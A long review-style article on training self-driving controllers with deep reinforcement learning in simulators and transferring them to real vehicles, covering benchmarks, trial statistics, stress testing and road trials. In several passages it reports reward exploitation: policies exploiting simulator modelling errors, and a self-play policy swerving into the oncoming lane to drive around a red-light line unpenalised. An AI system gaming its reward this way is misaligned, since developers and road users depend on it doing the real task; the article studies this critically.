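# Deep reinforcement learning controllers on real vehicles: safety and reliability after training in simulation

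## How a driving controller is trained in simulation and put into a car

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network picks an action, a scoring rule assigns a number to the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. In driving, the trained network is a controller that turns sensor data into steering, braking or speed commands. Engineers write the scoring rule but not the driving rules. Unlike imitation learning, the method does not need a human driver to copy. Since the late 2010s, research groups have put such controllers into full-size cars, mostly on short routes and at low speed. They nearly always train the network in a simulator first, and most of the difficulty is in transferring it to a real car.

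### States, actions and rewards

In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to drive a simulated car along a path at a set speed. Their setup illustrates the basic terms of the field. Ten times a second, the network receives the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle, its own previous action, the target speed and a row of points on the path ahead. These inputs make up the *state*. When the sensors miss something that matters, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, researchers call the input an *observation* instead. The *action* consists of an acceleration of at most 2 m/s² in either direction and a steering rate of at most 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. The *policy* is the network, which maps states to actions.

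The *reward* is the score for one step. Here it increases with the distance covered, up to the permitted speed. It decreases when the car strays sideways from the path, exceeds that speed, accelerates or steers hard, or abruptly changes its acceleration or steering. The engineers choose a weight for each term, and these weights determine how the policy balances speed against accuracy and comfort. This formula has no term for other road users, so training with it would not teach the policy to avoid them.

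A policy that maximised only the reward of the next step would drive badly, because braking for a bend costs reward now and pays off seconds later. Training therefore maximises the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values produce more far-sighted behaviour (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2020). *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used γ = 0.98 and twenty decisions a second for a policy that later drove a full-size van. At those settings, a reward one second ahead counts about two thirds as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead counts about 13% as much.

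Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that two training algorithms dominate recent work on driving: proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then adjusts the network to favour actions that earned more reward than expected. It limits the size of each adjustment so that one bad batch of experience cannot wreck the policy. SAC stores past driving and learns from it repeatedly, with a bonus for varied actions so that it keeps exploring.

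The reward is used only during training. Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model, a large network that relates images to text, to supply part of it, so the policy drove on the road without that model. The policy took 2 milliseconds to make a decision on the van's computer, where a single pass through a vision-language model took 580 milliseconds.

### Why the training happens in a simulator

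Learning by trial and error takes a great deal of driving. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained policies that steered a full-size car from camera images. Each policy took about 100 million frames, equal to 115 days of driving, and all their experiments together took 100 years. One of their training setups gathered about 13 days of driving per day. Huang and colleagues needed far less, about 1.5 million steps, or 21 hours, using SAC and a simplified map of the surroundings as input.

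Much of that driving is bad. Near the end of ordinary training in dense simulated traffic, the three policies that Huang and colleagues compared still had between nine and eleven collisions per kilometre. Obstacles and crashes cost almost nothing to simulate, whereas real ones can ruin vehicles and endanger bystanders, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues noted in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021). Simulators can also repeat the same rare situation many times, and modern ones run thousands of robots in parallel.

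However, training favours whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can reach excellent simulated scores just by exploiting modelling errors. The same behaviour may be useless or dangerous on a real machine.

### From camera to wheels

In an automated vehicle, sensors record the surroundings, and perception software identifies roads and objects in the recordings. A planner or policy then chooses what to do, a low-level controller converts the choice into commands, and actuators move the steering, throttle and brakes.

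Huang and colleagues' van, a Ford E-Transit, runs this chain twenty times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each pass. A front camera takes a picture. Software resizes it (8.4 ms), and a segmentation network labels each pixel as road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian and so on (6.2 ms). A geometric projection, which assumes flat ground, turns the labels into a *bird's-eye-view map*, a top-down grid covering 20 by 20 metres (10.1 ms). The policy receives this map, fifteen points of the route ahead and the van's own speed, steering and throttle readings. It outputs the desired curvature of the path, κ, and the desired speed (2 ms).

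From there on it is ordinary control engineering. The bicycle model, a formula for a simplified car with one front and one rear wheel, gives the front-wheel angle

δ = arctan(Lκ)

where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. For the speed, a PID controller computes throttle or brake from the current speed error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. After a safety layer has checked the commands, they go over the vehicle's data bus to the actuators. The computation takes 26.8 milliseconds in all, leaving aside camera capture and data transmission, and in that time a van at the trial's limit of 15 km/h travels 11 centimetres.

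The van has now moved, and the next picture depends on how it moved. A test with this feedback is a *closed loop*. A small steering error in a closed loop shifts the vehicle and can grow, whereas an error made on replayed video has no effect on the next frame. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, points to evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results about which inputs cause failures.

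### Where the policy sits in the chain

Developers can have the network pass its output to a conventional controller at almost any level of control. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a highway test with 100 vehicles in which the policies acted through the cars' cruise control, one of the highest levels at which this hand-over happens.

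| Output of the policy | What turns it into motion | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel angle | The steering actuator; a PID controller holds a constant speed | Osiński and colleagues, most models |
| Next waypoint, within 5 m of the car | A proprietary steering controller | Osiński and colleagues, one model |
| Desired curvature and speed | Bicycle model and PID controller | Huang and colleagues |
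| Planned path for the next 4 seconds | A path-tracking controller with speed feedback | Steinecker and colleagues |
| Cruise-control speed | The car's adaptive cruise control | Jang and colleagues |

The choice matters for safety because it determines which errors reach the wheels. With direct steering, every abrupt change in the network's output reaches them. One model by Osiński and colleagues, which chose from a fixed set of steering angles, drove with a severe side-to-side wobble. A conventional controller placed after the network can measure the car's actual motion and correct for some of the simulator's errors in modelling it. Software can also check a planned path for collisions before the car drives it.

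A policy that outputs a steering angle can command a jump too sudden for any steering system to follow. To avoid this, Steinecker and colleagues had their policy output a steering rate instead, so the front wheels can turn by at most about 3 degrees in a tenth of a second.

Having the policy output higher-level commands also has drawbacks. When Huang and colleagues had the policy output curvature and speed instead of direct commands, the success rate on ten simulated routes fell from 57% to 37%, partly because the speed controller lagged behind the policy's output. Real cars may also contain further control layers that the developers cannot inspect. Aljalbout and colleagues describe manufacturers' firmware that filters or limits commands, and general-purpose simulators leave this firmware out. A tracking controller also does not correct the policy's bad decisions, so if the policy plans a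 path into a parked car, a controller that follows the path accurately will cause a collision.

### Three gaps between simulator and road

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator controls a real vehicle. Aljalbout and colleagues rightly distinguish this loss from the differences between simulator and road that cause it, because those differences always exist but a robust policy may still drive well in both.

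Part of the loss comes from an *observation gap*, the difference between real and simulated sensor data. The policy for the Ford van was first trained on the simulator's own map of the surroundings, which was complete and free of error, but a real van has to reconstruct the map from a camera. Huang and colleagues tested this reconstruction on 200 simulated images. It marked 51% of the map as road when the true figure was 31%, and the vehicles and pedestrians it drew had less than 1% overlap with the true ones. Because the images were simulated, these figures don't include any error caused by differences between simulated and real images.

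The *dynamics gap* arises because the real car responds differently to the same command. The simulated car in that study has a wheelbase of 2.875 metres, and the van's is 3.67 metres. By the bicycle formula, a bend of 20 metres' radius takes a front-wheel angle of 8.2 degrees in the simulated car and 10.4 degrees in the van. If the policy had learned to output this angle directly, its 8.2 degrees would send the van round a radius of 25.5 metres, and ten metres into the bend the van would be about half a metre wide of its path. Feedback would correct some of this error, but late. Wheelbase is easy to account for because it can be looked up. Steinecker and colleagues list tyre temperature, tyre pressure, load and road surface among the other influences on a car's motion, and they consider an accurate model of all of them infeasible.

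The *task gap* comes from roads, traffic and events that the simulator did not contain. Huang and colleagues trained in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested in four others. Success dropped from 57% to 10% or less, even with the same simulated car and perfect map. Osiński and colleagues trained without any moving cars or pedestrians and then drove in real traffic, so they regarded as unavoidable some *interventions*, moments when the safety driver takes control.

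The gaps compound one another. A distorted map leads to a poor command, the car carries it out imperfectly, and the car ends up in a position that training never covered. But a better camera or more careful calibration doesn't narrow the task gap, so good driving on a simple test street is weak evidence that the car can handle a busy junction.

### Randomising, measuring and transferring

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's appearance or physics during training so that reality looks like one more variation. Osiński and colleagues used ten weather settings and two levels of rendering quality, and added noise, blur and brightness changes to the camera image. For two further models they also varied the physics, drawing a new target speed, steering response and reaction delay at the start of each training episode. On the real car, visual variation helped, but physical variation gave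 disappointing results that the group could not yet explain.

In *system identification*, engineers measure the real car and set the simulator to match. The same group measured the largest steering angle and how long a steering command takes to have an effect. Measurement gives precise values for properties that stay fixed, such as steering geometry. Randomisation can cover properties that change from day to day, but it makes training harder.

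Huang and colleagues focused mostly on connecting the policy to the vehicle. They took the wheelbase and steering limit from the van's manual, calibrated the camera with a checkerboard and tuned the PID controller in ten minutes of driving tests. This took about half an hour in total. In the simulator, they trained the policy in two stages, first with the new curvature-and-speed output and the perfect map, then with maps made from simulated camera images. An earlier attempt to change input and output at the same time had made training unstable.

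Both groups then put their policy into a real vehicle without further training, which is called *zero-shot transfer*. The term applies only to the policy. Both vehicles also relied on segmentation networks trained on real street images, and someone had to drive the van's route manually beforehand to record it.

### How to read a result from twenty runs

Runs with a real vehicle are slow and need a safety driver, so most studies report about 20 per scenario. Huang and colleagues report 18 successes in 20 runs of following another vehicle. The best estimate of the success rate is 90%, but a true rate of 75% or 97% could also have produced that count.

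A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson is a good choice for so few runs, and *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to the failures of reinforcement-learning policies. For 18 successes in 20 runs, the interval is about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 15 successes in 20 runs, the interval is about 51% to 91%.

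If each run fails with probability p, the chance of 20 runs without a failure is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p reaches 13.9%. After 20 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 14%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

Comparing policies takes even more data. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 runs per policy, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. In the van trials, the difference between 18 successes and 14 may be due to chance, but the difference between 15 and 2 at a stop sign is not. Percentages alone don't show how many runs were made, so *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends giving the counts. For example, 15 successes in 18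 runs against 11 in 17 is too little data to show a clear win, but it looks like one when reported as 83% against 65%.

All of these calculations assume independent runs under the same conditions. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new disturbances for each run. It is harder on the road, because real runs share a vehicle, a crew, a road and the weather. Huang and colleagues did all their driving on one day in December 2025, with one van at one site, and they call the result a proof of concept. The interval from 68% to 99% applies only to that van under those conditions, and estimating reliability on a wet road or another street would require new runs.

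## What tests inside simulators show, and how well they predict the road

A simulator can supply millions of kilometres of driving in an hour, which removes the shortage of test runs. The most impressive results come from *self-play*, in which many copies of one policy drive on the same simulated roads and learn from all their encounters. The best of these policies now score above 90 out of 100 on a standard planning test. There is far less evidence on how well such scores predict the performance of a real car.

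### Learning to drive among copies

The best-known system is Apple's Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). It simulates 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A single network controls every road user, from pedestrians to heavy trucks, and PPO trains it on their combined experience.

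Each road user gets a random destination and its own random weights for the terms of the reward, such as collisions, red lights and comfort. As a result, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy receives the sizes, positions and speeds of its neighbours but not their destinations or reward weights, so it has to handle drivers it cannot predict. The team also makes up to 5% of them occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments.

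Most simulated traffic is uneventful. On a quiet straight road the reward is close to PPO's prediction, so there is little to learn. Gigaflow discards such steps, about 80% of the total, which more than doubles the speed of training. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. This speed is partly due to the policy taking map points and a list of nearby objects as input instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that, until recently, self-play in driving generally did not use camera images.

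After training, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For reference, the paper cites an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and one study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that found a crash every 24,800 kilometres.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. For this test the team removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored regular traffic lights and made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side to the policy. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three. Most importantly, all 50 drivers in each world were copies of the same policy with the cautious settings. The cars also averaged only about 20 km/h (3 million kilometres in 17.5 years). The result shows that the policy can drive among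 copies of itself almost without crashing, but it is not an estimate of how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

### Benchmark scores and the 2026 successors

Public benchmarks are a harder test, because other software controls the traffic. A common one, val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, taken from nuPlan's recorded drives in four cities. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, progress, comfort and compliance with some traffic rules. In the reactive version, the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

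On the nuPlan benchmark, Gigaflow scored 93.8 without training on nuPlan data, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 92.2. On three sets of CARLA routes, it scored between 92 and 99, while the strongest hand-written driver, which also had perfect information, scored between 83 and 92. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The authors reviewed all 187 and held their policy responsible for five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into it or the scenario began with a collision.

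Two industrial teams have since passed Gigaflow's val14 score. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the driving-simulator company Applied Intuition, filled real street maps with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, trained a policy, DriveRL, in simulated worlds that start from recorded traffic scenes. DriveZero itself is a second network that uses only cameras and learned by copying DriveRL's driving.

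| Policy | val14, reactive traffic | A different test | On a real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | 92 on long CARLA routes | No, all work was in simulation |
| TerraZero | 94.19 | 70.87 on InterPlan, a set of rare situations | No, listed as future work |
| DriveRL | 94.25 | 89.18 on a harder nuPlan set | Yes, on a small fleet |

The differences in the val14 column are small, and even a perfect result there would be weak evidence about rare failures, because the whole test covers less than five hours of driving. A policy that completed all 1,118 scenarios without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.27% per scenario (one-sided 95% confidence), or about one failure every hour and a half of driving.

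A score above the human one also may not mean that a controller drives better than a person. Wu and colleagues report that a recorded human drive scores only 82 when nuPlan replays it among reactive traffic. The simulated cars soon move differently from the real ones, and the recording cannot respond to them.

DriveRL is the only policy in the table with a reported road test. Xiaomi retrained it with self-play on the company's own driving logs and added recorded errors from the onboard perception software to its input. In the car, other software detects objects, builds a local map and supplies the next points of the route. The team reports that DriveRL controlled a vehicle in closed loop on a crowded urban road. *DriveZero* describes the deployment in one paragraph and mentions a video, but does not report the distance driven, interventions or failures, so road performance cannot yet be compared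 with the simulated scores.

In self-play mode, DriveRL also controls some of the surrounding cars during training. This made little difference to its nuPlan scores. The team's explanation is that nuPlan's own traffic follows the IDM formula, so more natural interaction doesn't raise the score. They still used self-play for the real cars, so by their account the benchmark barely reflects a choice they thought important for the road.

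### Scores often fail to carry over between simulators

If a score in one simulator does not predict the score in another, it is unlikely to predict driving on a road. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scores 92.13 on nuPlan's val14 benchmark but 42 on InterPlan, which changes nuPlan scenes to include accident sites, roadworks and jaywalkers. Both benchmarks use the same scoring formula, so the drop comes from the different situations, and this task gap appears even though no real car is involved. TerraZero, which was trained on similar situations, drops less, to 70.87. It loses points mainly because it makes too little progress along its route.

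Camera-based driving shows a similar pattern. The best version of Xiaomi's camera network scores 95.3 on NAVSIM, slightly above the human driver's 94.8, but NAVSIM only scores a short planned path against recorded traffic. On HUGSIM, the network drives in closed loop through scenes reconstructed from real camera recordings. There it completes 54.5% of the route on average, the best result of the methods compared.

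In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu followed Gigaflow's general self-play approach with networks a tenth of the size. They used a map of Tartu, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 on the standard CARLA test routes, against Gigaflow's 93. At first the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, because steering and acceleration respond modestly differently there than in the training simulator. They began to work only after the group randomly varied the steering and acceleration response by up to 10% during training, without giving the policies those values as input. The group considers the policies' collision rates too high for real traffic.

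Commercial simulators also give different results. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg et al., 2021) tested a pedestrian detection system in two of them, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. An automated search found dangerous scenarios in both, but running the same scenarios in each simulator produced notable differences in which tests violated the safety requirements and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. The paper recommends using more than one simulator.

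### The same test in a simulator and on a vehicle

Few studies repeat their simulator tests on a physical vehicle. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did so with a full-size car at a closed test site. The researchers generated many variations of a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road, ran them in a simulator and then staged some of them on the track. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

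This makes the simulator quite useful for choosing which tests to stage. Its false alarms waste some track time, but the missed dangers, about one in fifteen of the apparently safe cases, matter more because a developer who trusted the simulator would never have staged them. The percentages come from a small number of track tests of one kind, and the car ran a conventional driving system, not a reinforcement-learning policy. Simulated results may well be less reliable for a policy trained in the same simulator, because it could have adapted to the simulator's errors. In Osiński and colleagues' road trials with a Volkswagen, simulated scores correlated only weakly with real ones.

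Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested lane-keeping networks on a Donkey Car, a model car at roughly 1:16 scale, and on a simulated copy of the car and its track. The networks had learned by imitation. The researchers gave the real and simulated cars corrupted and deliberately misleading camera images. Some kinds of test gave the same outcome in both settings, but others did not, even though the simulated copy was faithful. The physical car had no instrument for measuring how well it was driving, so the researchers estimated this from its camera images, and some of the disagreement may come from that estimate.

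Model cars have real cameras, real lighting, delays and worn parts, and they can crash repeatedly without hurting anyone. They are therefore a cheap way to test whether a vision network can handle real images as well as rendered ones. These tests reveal little about how a full-size car moves. With braking at 5 m/s², a model car travelling at 1.5 m/s stops in about 23 centimetres, while a car at 50 km/h needs more than 19 metres. A delay of a fifth of a second adds 30 centimetres for the model and almost 3 metres for the full-size car. Tyre forces, load and body roll also don't scale down neatly. A failure on a model car is a good reason to look for the same failure on a full-size one, but success on a model car does not show that the controller will work at full size.

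### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Good policies fail so rarely that most random tests find no failures. *Adaptive stress testing* uses a second learning program to search for them. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's movement or an error in the sensor data. It receives a high reward if the car hits someone and a penalty for every improbable disturbance.

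The penalty is usually based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Over a run, these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the search looks for the most likely way to crash. Without the penalty, it would find absurd cases, such as a pedestrian who sprints into the side of the car. In the crosswalk tests, a deep reinforcement learning search found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a classical tree search, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

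This gives developers examples to fix but not a failure rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to estimate that rate in the *Nature* paper *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They train the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when these are most likely to expose a weakness, then correct the crash count to account for the added danger.

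The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a sequence of events x in normal traffic, and q(x) its probability in the hostile test traffic. A crash in the test then counts not as 1 but as

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. The weights cancel the exaggeration exactly, because q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x).

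Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 normal runs, and the tested policy crashes in 2% of those cases. The true crash rate is two per million runs, so a plain simulation produces one crash per 500,000 runs on average. If the test traffic instead cuts in once every ten runs, there is a crash about every 500 runs. Weighting each crash by 1/1,000 to correct for the more frequent cut-ins gives the same estimate of two per million, with a thousandth of the runs.

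Teaching the surrounding cars when to attack is hard because almost every moment of driving is harmless, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains mostly on moments that teach it little. Feng and colleagues therefore remove the non-critical states from the training data and join up the critical ones, which is why the method is called "dense". Gigaflow discards uninformative steps for much the same reason. The evaluation ran between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster with the trained traffic than with normal traffic.

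The estimate is unbiased under two conditions. First, the test traffic must be able to produce every kind of crash that can happen in the normal traffic model, however rarely, because a crash with q(x) = 0 is never counted. Second, p(x) must describe real traffic. Feng and colleagues derive p(x) from recorded human driving. If the recordings miss some behaviour, the method will still produce a precise estimate quickly, but it will be the crash rate for traffic without that behaviour.

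### A real car among virtual traffic

A real vehicle can replace part of the simulation. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe one version in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration*. A real car drives on an empty lot while a computer tracks its motion and moves a virtual car in the same way through a simulated street. The driving software receives sensor data from the virtual street, and its commands go to the real steering, throttle and brakes. If the virtual car hits a virtual pedestrian, no one is hurt.

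Feng and colleagues tested their own method in a similar way. They drove a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one, among simulated vehicles trained to create hazards. The tests therefore included real road surfaces, delays and vehicle responses.

These tests largely remove the dynamics gap, at least for the surface and speeds of the test site. The observation gap remains wherever the software receives simulated sensor data, and if the software is given a list of the virtual cars instead, the test skips detection altogether. The virtual drivers still follow a traffic model. Because the car moves in real time, these tests cannot produce thousands of years of driving in a week. They work best for checking a limited number of dangerous cases that a faster search has already found.

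### Errors that training and testing share

A policy that exploits a mistake in its training simulator will still pass in a test simulator that has the same mistake. In the Tartu group's training simulator, for example, a traffic light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and crossing the line on red reduces the reward. One policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and continue through the red light, which the training simulator does not register as a violation. The group discovered this because CARLA checks red lights differently. The trick accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest came from differences in the rules, in cases where the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the junction.

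Mistakes about other drivers are harder to notice. Sisask and colleagues also set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that had to give way, with the same policy driving both. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the cases the car on the main road gave way, and hiding the give-way line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The copies had developed their own convention. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and the two might well collide. *SPACeR* (2025) names this kind of divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies in the real world.

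The standard benchmarks do not rule out such overlaps between training and test traffic. DriveRL's normal training uses an approximation of IDM for the surrounding cars, and the reactive version of val14 also uses IDM, so part of DriveRL's high score there may come from having trained in similar traffic.

Testing in a second simulator helps only where its assumptions differ from those of the training simulator, and many simulators make the same simplifications. Gigaflow and DriveRL, for example, both use a bicycle model to calculate how cars move. In its basic form, this model assumes that tyres never slip sideways, which is reasonable at low speed on dry asphalt but wrong when a car takes a wet bend too fast. If both the training and test simulators leave out this slip, more simulated driving will not reveal the problem. Measurements from a real vehicle can reveal it, so some approval rules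 require developers to show that their simulator is credible before its results count.

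## Trials on real cars: following lanes and routes

In most early road trials, a learned policy had the easy task of staying in its lane or following a given route while a safety driver dealt with other traffic. The trials from 2018 to 2022 still provide the most detailed published accounts of failures, although newer training methods have surpassed the ones they used. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that real-world use of simulator-trained policies remains limited, and only a few trials since 2025 have both used a full-size vehicle and reported numerical results.

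### Learning on the car itself (2018)

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at the British company Wayve avoided the sim-to-real gap by training their policy on a real car. They used a two-seat electric Renault Twizy on 250 metres of private road, at no more than 10 km/h. The policy received the image from one front camera, the speed and the steering angle, and set the steering and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver intervened, so the policy received more reward the further it drove without help.

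After 11 episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres, the car drove the whole road without an intervention. For comparison, driving straight ahead at constant speed led to 11 interventions on the same road.

The successful version used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. A version that worked from raw pixels trained for 35 episodes and still needed one intervention. The team concluded that compression greatly improved reliability. A difference of one intervention over 250 metres is weak evidence for that, especially as the results come from the best run of each version, but the evidence that compression sped up learning is stronger. Compression had made little difference in the simulator the team built to tune the training settings, so a group that relied on the simulator alone would probably have dropped it.

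Training on a real car requires a human to catch every mistake and drive the car back to the middle of the road. The team also needed an "undo" function for episodes cut short because someone else wanted to use the road. As the policy improves, interventions become rarer and the training signal weaker. Fifteen minutes of training was enough for one short road, but each of Osiński and colleagues' policies needed months of driving, which no safety driver could supervise.

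*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach further on an unmanned ground vehicle, without a reward formula. Whenever the human supervisor intervenes, the training algorithm assigns +1 to the human's action and −1 to the policy's rejected one. It then spreads these values to moments when nobody intervened. The policy learns more from each intervention this way, but a human still has to watch the vehicle throughout training.

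### Ten models on nine routes (2019)

The trials by Osiński and colleagues with Volkswagen provide the best evidence of which design choices matter on the road. The group tested ten models on nine routes totalling about 2.5 kilometres, in more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 km/h. If they spread the drives evenly, each model drove each route four or five times and covered about 11 kilometres.

The policy received a front-camera image of only 134 by 84 pixels and a segmented copy that distinguished road, road markings and everything else. It also received the car's speed and acceleration and a navigation command such as "turn right". It controlled only the steering, which it updated ten times a second. The group had rebuilt part of the test area in the simulator, and four of the nine routes had appeared in training. The other five were a harder test because the policy had not trained on them.

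The streets were open to other vehicles and pedestrians, and the safety driver had instructions to take over whenever a situation looked risky. The score was the share of the distance the car drove without the driver's help. A policy can score highly on this measure despite a serious problem. On a route of average length, about 280 metres, a policy that fails at one dangerous junction and needs help for 14 metres still scores 95%.

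| Change from the base model | Result on the real car |
|---|---|
| None | Very good |
| Fewer visual variations in training | Worst of the ten |
| Fixed set of steering angles | Bad, with severe wobbling |
| Fixed angles, plus regularisation and less randomness in the actions | Much better, wobbling almost gone |
| Regularisation alone | Slightly better than the base model |
| Segmented image only | Slightly weaker than the base model |
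| Extra training task of predicting depth | No improvement |
| Waypoints as output, with a separate branch of the network for each navigation command | Better in turns |
| Randomised physics, network without memory | Substandard |
| Randomised physics, network with memory | Slightly worse than without memory |

Regularisation here means a penalty on large network weights, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. It helped both times, but in the model with fixed angles the group also changed the randomness of the actions, so the two effects are hard to separate.

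The model trained with fewer visual variations learned faster, probably because the task was easier, but it did worse in a simulated town and weather it had never seen. That test correctly predicted trouble on the road, while the model's fast progress in training was misleading.

The failure of randomised physics is more puzzling, because the technique had worked for other robots. In theory, a network with memory should be able to estimate how quickly the steering responds from the first seconds of a drive, and adapt to it. The group suspected that its random values did not match the real car well, or that the larger networks had overfitted. They trained only one to four networks per variant and reported noisy results, so the table shows tendencies rather than reliable effect sizes.

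### Predicting road performance without driving

Simulated and real scores correlated poorly among models above a threshold of decent driving. A simulator may therefore still be useful for rejecting very poor policies, even if not for picking the best of the good ones.

Some of the weakness may come from the road scores. Traffic, light and the safety driver's judgement vary from drive to drive, and this noise lowers any correlation. Let r be the true correlation and R the share of the variation in road scores that reflects real differences between models. If the simulated scores are free of noise, the measured correlation is about

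r√R

With R = 0.5, even a simulator that predicted the models' true quality perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.71. R is likely to be small among decent models, because they differ little.

The group also tried a measure that needs neither a simulator nor a test drive by the policy. A human drove seven of the routes once while the car recorded the camera images and the steering. The researchers then gave the same images to each policy and calculated the mean absolute error

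E = (1/N) Σ |policy's steering − human's steering|

over the N images. Models with a smaller error tended to drive a larger share of the distance on their own. The group called the trend clear but statistically rather weak. It also included weak models, which makes a trend easier to find, so the comparison with the simulator is not quite fair. Still, there is a good reason why this measure might work better: the images are real, so a policy that misreads real shadows or road markings gets a bad score.

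Like any replay test, the measure does not show how errors build up. One policy might always steer one degree too far left at the front wheels, while another alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too far right ten times a second. Their errors are the same size on average. The alternating errors nearly cancel out, but in a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres the constant error would, if nothing corrected it, shift the car sideways by 1.3 metres over 20 metres of road. A low error on recorded images is therefore only a reason to try a policy on the track.

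### A missing road marking and a misplaced route

In early experiments, Osiński and colleagues trained policies only in CARLA's first two towns, where all road markings are double lines. When they ran these policies on footage of real roads, the policies did not respond to single lines. More driving in the same towns would not have fixed this, but adding new maps with single lines did. Replaying real footage was enough to find the problem.

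The other failure came from the reward, part of which encouraged the policy to follow a route made of checkpoints joined by straight lines. On one bend the checkpoints were too far apart, so the line between them crossed the kerb. The policy learned to cut the bend in the simulator, and the real car did much the same. The group noticed the mistake only after the road test.

It takes little to cause such an error. On a bend of radius R, a straight line between two checkpoints a distance c apart cuts inside the curve by about

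c² / 8R

For checkpoints 15 metres apart on a bend with a 20-metre radius, this is 1.4 metres. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

The behaviour transferred almost perfectly from simulation to the car, so the error was not a sim-to-real gap. Better graphics or a more accurate model of the car would have reproduced it even more faithfully. Finding such a mistake before a road test requires a check that does not depend on the reward, such as drawing the reference route on a map or counting contacts with the kerb.

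Rewards can also be incomplete without containing a bug. Kendall and colleagues pointed out that a policy rewarded for distance driven without infractions may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. This could not show up in their own trial, where the car followed a single road and had no destination.

### A simulator made from recorded drives (2020)

Researchers at MIT reduced the observation gap by building their simulator from real video. They first presented the work in a 2019 workshop paper, *Real-World Autonomous Vehicle Control Trained Entirely Within Data-Driven Simulation*. Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020) give the full account in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*.

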